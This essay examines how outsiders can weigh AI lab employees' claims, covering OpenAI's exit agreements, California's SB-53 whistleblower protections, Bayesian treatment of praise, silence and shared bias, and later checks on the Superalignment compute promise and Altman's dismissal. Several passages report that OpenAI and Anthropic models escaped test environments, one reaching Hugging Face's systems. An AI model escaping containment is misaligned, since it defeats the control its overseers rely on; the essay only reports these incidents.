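Employees who reach an unbiased conclusion may still be unable to publish it or the evidence for it. Labs require staff to keep company secrets, which often include the most useful evidence about what happens inside the lab, such as the results of an unpublished safety test or the discussion before a launch. Vendrov chose his stories partly because telling them did not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. As a result, readers learn about the croissants, the massage therapist and the mood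 at lunch, but much less about how Anthropic made decisions. Outsiders who rely on such memoirs may learn far more about a lab's atmosphere than about its safety practices.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly objected to these restrictions in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their objection that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking up. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers the signatories feared were legal.

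A company may also review what its staff want to publish. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get its approval for public writing specifically about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. He said he would regard losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous, but they restrict him most on the subjects where his job gives him the greatest advantage over outsiders. He also expected informal pressure from colleagues, and warned readers that he would not feel obliged to speak out every time he disagreed with the company.

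Fear of dismissal can discourage employees from objecting even when a company has done nothing wrong. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out that almost nobody can prove whether such a firing is retaliation. Colleagues considering their own objections can't be sure whether it is, either.

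### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts, which a confidentiality agreement would not cover. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a document that contained both kinds of terms and bound them for life. According to Vox, even acknowledging that the document existed would violate it. Staff who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

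Vested equity is equity that employees have already earned by staying long enough, so OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay, often worth millions of dollars. In two cases the company gave people seven days to sign, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause that required the employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

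Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to warn the public about AI. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo could not have known that the company would later let him keep it.

After the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature shows that the documents reached him, though not that he read the provisions.

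OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May 2024, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of its past employees. Quartz quoted an exception for people whose agreement was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Outsiders could not easily tell who remained bound, because those people might not be allowed to say so.

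Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat of losing them could have kept people quiet. The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from learning about the agreements, so before May 2024, someone who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that most of them were satisfied.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in a narrower set of cases. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which pay departing staff extra money for signing. Some agreements were unclear about whether people could disclose that they had signed. Anthropic said it was removing the terms, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Employees who refused Anthropic's terms could lose a severance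 payment, while those who refused OpenAI's risked losing shares they had already earned. But outsiders had not known that either company gave departing staff a financial reason to stay silent, and both companies changed their practices only after the public learned of OpenAI's terms.

### What whistleblower law protects

California has since given lab employees some legal protection through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB-53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. An older state law already protected employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities. SB-53 makes more kinds of conduct illegal, so employees can report more under the older law.

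According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that their company has breached SB-53 itself can tell a government agency or a manager, and the company may not retaliate. For example, SB-53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

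A smaller group, employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", can report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. That phrase could cover much of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and a court may have to decide which. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve an AI system giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A large cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help would not qualify.

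Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025) criticised the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed its protection of internal reports and its requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace. But the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously, and LawAI thought companies would probably be able to.

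California's SB-53 doesn't protect contractors and outside evaluators who act as whistleblowers, even though labs often use them to test models for danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law, although an employee can also sue for damages. The law applies only to companies that have used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

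Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government body, because at that point nobody had broken a rule and the likely damage might have fallen below California's threshold. Employees in New York would have a better claim, because that state's law also covers serious dangers that are not illegal and has no 50-casualty threshold.

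A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees anywhere in the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not it breaks a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

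Even a generous version of these laws would do little to protect most testimony about net impact. SB-53 protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, even in an emergency. It would not cover a letter like Zarkesh's. An employee who believes that their lab has accelerated the race, or misjudged its competitors, has no violation to report, and no agency is responsible for investigating the claim.

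### What silence shows

Employees who say nothing may be satisfied, or they may be busy, loyal to friends, worried about their shares, or bound by a contract. The more likely they would have been to voice serious concerns, the more strongly their silence suggests they have none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a lab and 40 of them have serious concerns about its safety practice. If everyone is free to speak and half of the worried people go public, 20 of the 80 who stay silent are worried. If a non-disparagement agreement leaves only one worried person in 20 willing to speak, two go public, and 38 of the 98 who stay silent are worried. A person's silence therefore lowers the chance that they are worried from 40% to 25% without the agreement, but only to about 39% with it.

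Contracts can also make praise misleading. A former employee who has promised not to criticise a lab can still compliment it, so the public hears only from those who were happy. Former staff can help by stating publicly that they are under no such obligation, as some who left OpenAI have done. If most do, someone who doesn't may be under a restriction, or may just not want the attention.

Companies routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and satisfied employees sign them too, so silence under a contract isn't a sign that the lab has something to hide. Silence is better evidence about a specific event that many people would have seen. If a lab's leaders had cancelled a safety test in front of 200 employees, and dozens of them had since left with no restriction on discussing it, somebody would probably have mentioned it. If only three people had been in the room, and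 all three still worked at the lab, the absence of any report would be very weak evidence that the test wasn't cancelled.

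## How to weigh a claim from someone with a stake

A listener can allow for a speaker's stake by estimating how likely the speaker was to make the same claim whether or not it was true. An employee's approval is worthless as evidence only if it was certain in advance, and for most employees it wasn't.

### How far praise and criticism should move a listener

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a lab a 50% chance of being net positive, and an employee is about to say publicly what they think of it. If the lab is net positive, the employee will praise it 90% of the time and criticise it 10%. If it isn't, the employee will still praise it 70% of the time, because of loyalty, shares and sincere mistakes, and criticise it 30%.

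The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose half of 200 labs are net positive, and employees praise 90 of the net-positive labs and 70 of the others. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 70, or about 1.3. Of the 160 praised labs, 90 are net positive, so praise raises a listener's estimate that a lab is net positive only from 50% to 56%. Employees criticise the remaining 40 labs, of which 10 are net positive, so hearing a single critic lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%.

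Criticism has the larger effect because it is rarer. Employees praise 80% of the labs in this example, and the frequent small improvements in a listener's opinion of a lab exactly balance the occasional large declines. So a listener can't know in advance which way an honest inquiry will change their opinion. Someone who is sure they will think better of a lab after talking to its staff should either think better of it already or plan to give the conversation less weight.

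Criticism is not always strong evidence, though, because some people would criticise any employer. If 10% of employees would criticise a good lab and 12% a bad one, hearing an employee's criticism lowers a listener's confidence that the lab is good only from 50% to about 45%. The listener therefore needs some idea of how often this kind of person complains about places that don't deserve it. A critic who also gives the lab credit where it is due, or who spoke well of earlier employers, is less likely to complain about everything.

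### Statements against interest

For similar reasons, American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. A witness in court takes an oath, the jury can watch the witness's manner, and the other side can cross-examine. According to a court opinion that Lewis & Clark Law School uses for teaching, statements made elsewhere generally lack these protections.

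One exception covers statements against interest, which are claims that would harm the speaker if believed. Under U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the speaker must be unavailable to testify. The statement must also so clearly damage the speaker's finances or property, undermine a legal claim of theirs, or expose them to liability that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that tends to expose the speaker to prosecution also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

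The test is about what the speaker believed, and a sincere speaker can be wrong. As Mills reported, Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, which is good evidence that he meant his warning. His sacrifice has no bearing on whether he was right about how other companies would behave.

Speakers must also know what they are risking. In North Carolina's version of the rule, the speaker must have understood at the time that the statement could be incriminating, according to the UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest* (2023). If an employee mentions over dinner that her team skipped a test, without realising that anyone would mind, she has not made a statement against interest in this sense. Her remark may still be excellent evidence, because she had no reason to slant it.

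People often mix claims that could hurt them with claims that couldn't. North Carolina courts can admit remarks that don't incriminate the speaker, but only if they are integral to the ones that do. Listeners should be at least as strict. If an employee admits his own mistake and then says that a rival lab is far worse, only the admission could hurt him, and he may even have made it so that the comparison would be more believable.

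Which statements put the speaker's own interests at risk also depends on the speaker's current position. An employee with shares and friends at the lab has a lot to lose by criticizing it. A former employee who has joined a competitor or become well known as a critic may lose more by praising the lab than by criticizing it.

### Warnings that also advertise

It is harder to tell whether a claim serves an employee's interest when the claim is that AI could kill everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Their endorsement looks like a statement against interest, since it could frighten customers and invite regulation.

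Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings are also part of the sales effort, whether or not anyone intends it. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies and need the technology to be very powerful. If AI is powerful enough to end civilisation, it can presumably also do routine work such as answering customers' email. Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replied that a risk can be real and still help to sell the product.

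In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) rejected the stronger theory that the warnings are a ploy to raise share prices, win favourable rules or distract people from present harms. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also traced Amodei's worries about superintelligence to 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

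Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI is dangerous. If researchers without a financial stake give much the same warning, such a stake can't explain most of it, and a listener who distrusts every lab employee can rely on the survey instead. Serazio's point still holds, because a sincere warning can also attract investors. But neither argument helps much in judging a lab's net impact. If staff at good and bad labs would warn about extinction equally often, then however much the warning should worry people about AI, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether their own lab does good.

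It helps to judge each claim in an employee's statement separately. "AI could kill everyone" may impress a customer, but "We released this model before we had finished testing it" would not, and it exposes the speaker's colleagues to blame. "That is why a careful company has to lead" serves the speaker's interest, even when it comes straight after an alarming admission.

### Bias that colleagues share

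One employee's praise raised the estimate of the listener in the first example from 50% to 56%. Someone who heard praise from five employees and applied the same ratio five times would reach 78%. That is correct only if the five formed their opinions independently, which people who work together rarely do.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people score a lab's net impact on a scale where zero is neutral, and that each report is the sum of three things:

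report = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the error that everyone at the lab shares, such as a general tendency to think well of its leaders. Noise is the error peculiar to one person. The listener starts with an estimate of their own, subtracts the amount by which they expect employees to exaggerate, and then moves some fraction of the way towards the corrected report. The best fraction depends on the variance of each part:

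weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

The prior variance is the listener's uncertainty about the lab before hearing anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is 4 and that an employee's claim has a noise variance of 1 and a bias variance of 3. The claim then gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 0.5. A listener who started at zero, expected employees to exaggerate by 2 points and heard a score of 5 would correct it to 3 and move halfway there, to 1.5. A claim from an unbiased outsider who knows much less, with a noise variance of 4, also gets a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, so in this example the employee's better information is worth exactly as much as the outsider's lack of bias.

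A bias of known size doesn't reduce the weight of an insider's claim. If employees always exaggerated by exactly 2 points, the listener could subtract 2 and give the result a weight of 4/5, well above the outsider's. Insiders lose their advantage because nobody knows how much to subtract.

Consulting more employees barely helps. The average of 100 employees' reports has a noise variance of 0.01, but the shared bias remains, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.57, and no number of employees could raise it above 4/7. The average of 100 independent outsiders' reports would get a weight of 0.99. One employee and one outsider with unrelated errors would together get 0.67, more than the 100 employees.

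But outsiders also read the same articles, follow the same commentators and repeat the same leaks. If three quarters of their noise variance came from sources they all shared, the average of 100 outsiders would get a weight of 0.57, the same as the insiders. A hundred hostile posts that rely on one former employee's story add little evidence beyond the story itself.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved a related result about people who simply agree or disagree with a claim. Suppose X believes the claim and Y agrees with X. The likelihood ratio for the two of them together is the ratio for X alone multiplied by this:

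P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

A follower who always copies a guru has a probability of 1 of agreeing whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who adopts the guru's opinion 80% of the time, if they do so equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong.

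Y's agreement with X counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman described two ways to meet this condition. Y may have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness, or may have examined X's reasons critically and been ready to reject them. At a lab, Y might be an engineer who ran a different safety test, or a colleague who spent a month looking for flaws in the argument that a model was safe. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener may assume people's views are independent until there is reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed because people in one field so often share influences. His caution seems even more appropriate for people who share an employer.

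### What speakers choose to leave out

The formula treats an employee's claim as a measurement with some error, but people also choose their words with the listener's reaction in mind. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can verify it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), such claims can convey the whole truth if the speaker and listener have identical interests, but the listener learns nothing useful if their interests are exactly opposed.

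*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the better the listener does, provided the two settle on the most informative arrangement available.

Suppose an employee knows how safe her lab is on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener considers every value equally likely, and she wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener would expect her to inflate it. The best she can do is to call the lab "poor" if the truth is below 0.3 and "fine" if it is above. The listener takes the middle of each range, so "poor" produces an estimate of 0.15 and "fine" 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, she wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is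 equally far from both estimates. Below 0.3 she does better by saying "poor", and above it "fine", so the listener can believe her.

If she wanted to inflate the estimate by only 0.01, the listener could believe her on a scale of as many as seven grades, but if she wanted to inflate it by 0.25 or more, she could tell the listener nothing useful. With the original figure of 0.1, "fine" covers 70% of the scale. A listener who hears from a moderately loyal employee that the lab's safety culture is fine has learned little more than that it probably isn't terrible.

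With checkable facts, by contrast, a lab's silence can be evidence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it. If the buyer can tell whenever the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is bad, so the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything. The same logic would apply to labs that had all taken a safety test with scores from 1 to 5. The labs with a 5 publish. Everyone then knows that a silent lab has at most a 4, so the labs with a 4 publish to avoid looking worse than they are. The labs with a 3 and then a 2 publish for the same reason, until only the labs with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing.

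Withholding a test result is grounds for suspicion only if outsiders know that the test took place, which they often don't, and the speaker is free to disclose the result, which employees under confidentiality agreements are not. Suspicion is more reasonable towards the lab itself, which can usually choose to release the result.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. If a lab ran 20 safety tests and its spokesperson described five, listeners should assume the other 15 went no better than the worst of those five.

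*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models in which people can lie freely and models in which they can't lie as the two ends of a continuum. Lab employees usually fall between them. An employee who misdescribes a meeting may face no penalty from the public, but the colleagues who attended will know. So a claim made where well-informed colleagues can contradict it deserves more weight than the same claim made privately to a journalist or a friend.

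### Reports of what leaders privately believe

Private claims about someone else's opinions are especially hard to judge. A lab's employees, and outsiders with friends there, sometimes report that its leaders take the dangers far more seriously than they admit in public. The speaker may really have talked to those leaders, and listeners are tempted to defer to someone with that access.

An outside visitor's favourable account of a lab's leaders calls for caution. Leaders of a powerful organisation want many people's cooperation and can easily sound sympathetic. They can talk about safety to a safety researcher and about growth to an investor, and both may think they have heard the leaders' real opinion. Visitors are also more likely to meet people at the lab who already agree with them. They then have reasons to give a generous account, because it makes them look influential, gives their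 views a powerful ally and helps them get invited back.

A report that the leaders privately disagree may also be wrong, because the person making it may have had one bad meeting or may want to alarm people into acting. But more of the pressures favour claims of agreement, and those pressures grow with the institution's power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders who share a visitor's concerns convince the visitor of this 90% of the time, and leaders who don't share them convince the visitor that they do 60% of the time. A listener who initially thought it 50% likely that the leaders shared the concerns should rise only to 60% if the visitor reports that they do, but fall to 20% if the visitor reports that they don't.

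Several people who report the same private view may all have heard it from one executive. If so, they are like the followers Goldman describes, and their reports together count as roughly one. A decision that required the leaders to give something up, such as delaying a launch, would be better evidence of their beliefs than any number of such conversations.

### Counting the leavers who speak out

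The number of former employees who have denounced a lab means little until one knows how many denunciations to expect. Yet people often cite it as proof that something is badly wrong, or that only a few malcontents think so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people have left a lab and three of them have publicly denounced it. If the lab is careful, 1% of those who leave will denounce it, so the expected number is three. If it is careless, 3% will, so the expected number is nine. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing a particular count of independent, fairly rare events when the average is known. Under it, the chance of exactly three denunciations is 22.4% if the lab is careful and 1.5% if it is careless. Three denunciations are therefore about 15 times more likely if the lab is careful, and a listener who began at even odds should now be about 94% sure that it is.

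Now suppose that non-disparagement agreements keep two thirds of the would-be critics quiet at either kind of lab. The expected number of denunciations falls to one for a careful lab and three for a careless one. The same three denunciations then have a probability of 6.1% if the lab is careful and 22.4% if it is careless. Because they are 3.7 times as likely from a careless lab, the listener should be about 79% sure that the lab is careless, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

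The calculation also assumes that leavers decide independently, but one resignation can prompt others. Suppose critics always came forward in groups of three. The listener would then have seen one group, when a careful lab would produce one on average and a careless lab three. Without the agreements, the evidence in the lab's favour would shrink from 15 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. The listener learns much more from three people who resigned in different years over different incidents than from three friends who left in the same week.

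A lab's growth can mislead people in the same way. A company that has tripled in size will tend to have more critics among its former staff even if its approach to safety hasn't changed.

### Choosing between informed people who disagree

Counting and averaging are less useful when two well-informed people contradict each other, as a loyal employee and a disillusioned former employee might. Goldman's paper is mainly about this problem, which it treats as a layperson's choice between rival experts. He considered five kinds of evidence: the rivals' arguments, their interests, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals by people qualified to judge the rivals.

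Laypeople usually can't check the technical steps in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman thought this was a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. He put less trust in quick and fluent replies, because people can learn to give those without knowing more. In arguments about a lab, even answering objections is an unreliable sign, because an employee may have a good answer that a contract forbids her to give. A former employee who quotes only public facts will then seem to have won the argument.

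For Goldman, credentials show that established authorities were satisfied with a person's methods and knowledge. A senior job at a lab shows that the lab's managers thought highly of someone. That is useful evidence of the person's technical ability, but nearly worthless as evidence that the person judges those managers accurately.

Goldman advised trusting an unbiased expert over a biased one when they are otherwise equal. He cited a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also have paid for studies of the drugs they most expected to do well.

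Goldman worried more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a layperson then struggles to find an expert without it. He gave the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to protect their funding. This kind of bias could affect lab employees and outside AI safety organisations whose donors give because they believe the danger is serious.

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", Alvin Goldman suggests that track records might be the best evidence of all. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular date in the next century, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. An employee's claim about what the next model will be able to do can be checked in a similar way, often within months. A claim about net impact never can, so a listener has to judge the speaker's reliability on easier questions and hope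 that it carries over to this one.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict, and proposes giving up on the problem.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows the real values of the probabilities in these calculations for any lab. To measure how often employees praise good labs and bad ones, a researcher would need a set of labs whose net impact was already known, and no such set exists. Correcting for bias by subtracting the average exaggeration has the same problem, because someone would first have to compare employees' opinions with the truth.

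Friedberg and colleagues could at least compare company-sponsored studies with independent ones. A similar study of AI labs would need many people who have the same inside information as employees but no stake in the labs, and very few such people exist.

A lab knows how many people have left, how many of them signed agreements restricting what they can say, and roughly how many raised safety concerns before leaving. If it published those figures, outsiders could estimate how many public critics to expect, though they would still have to guess how that number would differ at a more careful lab.

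Without such data, people can choose whatever probabilities lead to the answer they prefer. A lab's admirer may assume that 10% of employees would criticise a good lab and 12% a bad one, while an opponent may assume 10% and 30%. If both start at even odds and hear the same critic, the admirer will correctly calculate a 45% chance that the lab is good, and the opponent 25%. Writing the probabilities down before the critic speaks would make it harder to adjust them afterwards, but it wouldn't show whose were right.

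## Earlier warnings and assurances checked against later events

Nobody can look up how often lab employees are right about net impact, but some of their narrower claims are now old enough to check. In 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI and publicly warned about the company. In Anthropic's early years, its staff and leaders assured people that the company would show restraint. Court testimony, journalism and the companies' own documents have since shown whether many of these warnings and assurances were accurate.

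How to check a claim depends on its type. A document or another witness can confirm a factual claim about something that has already happened, such as a manager refusing a request. A prediction can't be checked until the events it describes have had time to happen. A promise is like a prediction about the speaker's own conduct, except that the speaker can make it come true. A verdict is an overall judgement, such as that a lab's leaders can't be trusted with a dangerous technology. Later events can make a verdict more or less plausible, but they rarely settle it.

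### The computing power OpenAI promised its safety team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power that AI research needs). In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

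Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. The team received a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between revisions. Five sources supported Leike's account and said the problem grew worse after the board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. One said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

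Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the subject in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

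Leike's factual claim has therefore held up well. The sources in the two investigations shouldn't count as ten independent witnesses, because some may have spoken to both publications and many probably shared the team's disappointment. But they disagreed about when the trouble began, which suggests they weren't all repeating an agreed story.

It is a little harder to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because it never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI also promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the 1% to 2% figure is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since. If that compute had doubled, the team would have been getting 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount, not so far below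 an even 5% a year. OpenAI could still say it was on schedule if it had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon and works on the company's current alignment team has partly defended the company. Roon says the team is one of OpenAI's largest research programmes, is among those with the most compute, and does much the same kind of work as Superalignment did. Mowshowitz accepts that the work is real but thinks most of it improves current systems and is not a viable way to control superintelligent ones. OpenAI could help settle the narrower question by publishing how much compute its alignment research has used since July 2023.

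### What other people who left OpenAI in 2024 said

Leike's best-known sentence was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." This is a judgment about priorities, but it implies factual claims about how the company followed its own procedures, and later testimony supports those claims.

In May 2026, Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. She did not believe him. *The New Yorker* also reported that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and that Altman did not mention this when he spent hours briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher and later a signatory of *A Right to Warn*,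 said that it was "kind of completely ignored."

These incidents are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier assurances. In a letter to Altman, the American legislators Warren and Trahan cited a 2022 statement in which OpenAI described analysing risks before deployment as its standard practice. But two lapses don't show how often the company skipped a review, and finding out would require a list of all its releases.

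In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments. A lab that neglected safety would be more likely to let this happen, but the disclosures support Leike less than they seem to. Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, announced similar escapes that same summer. The incidents may show that both companies were bad at containing their models, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI had the worse culture.

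Leike said in his parting message to OpenAI's staff that he believed they could bring about the cultural change that was needed (quoted in Sharon Goldman, *Fortune*, 2024). The signs since then have mostly been discouraging. OpenAI dissolved a team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it stopped mentioning safety when describing its most significant activities on a tax form. Altman told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run safety projects. The alignment team that roon describes is a more encouraging sign.

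Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders and in their ability to handle AGI responsibly. Murati's testimony makes his loss of trust in the leaders look reasonable, but it can't show how they would handle AGI, so whether he was right about that remains unresolved. But Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

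William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. That period ends in September 2027. Even if no AGI exists by then, Saunders won't have been clearly wrong, because he didn't say it would probably happen. Lab staff's track records would be easier to judge if their forecasts included probabilities.

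Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. The escapes of 2026 fit his view, since a company that can't reliably contain today's models probably isn't ready for much more capable ones. But people can disagree about what readiness requires, and a single event is unlikely to settle the question.

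*A Right to Warn* claimed in June 2024 that secrecy terms were keeping AI company staff quiet. This was true of OpenAI, whose exit agreements Vox had exposed a few weeks earlier. The signatories deserve credit for being right but not for foresight, because much of the evidence was already public. Their larger warnings about what AI might do to humanity are harder to check and remain unresolved.

### The directors who dismissed Altman and those who replaced them

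Well-placed insiders can also contradict each other. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff rebelled, Microsoft intervened, and Altman returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, then left, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board.

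In May 2024, Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal in *The Economist*, pointing to the board's duty to provide independent oversight. They also thought that later events were a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they mentioned Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, replied there that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the matter and rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. They said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact.

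OpenAI's account of the dismissal contradicts Toner and McCauley's less than it appears to. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Toner and McCauley complained that Altman had not been honest with the board, which is not among the concerns the lawyers ruled out.

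The lawyers also found that the old board's announcement accurately described its decision and reasons. This may mean only that the directors were truthful about why they acted, not that they were right about Altman. His openness with the new directors doesn't show whether they were right either, since a chief executive could easily be frank with a board that supports him after being evasive with one that didn't.

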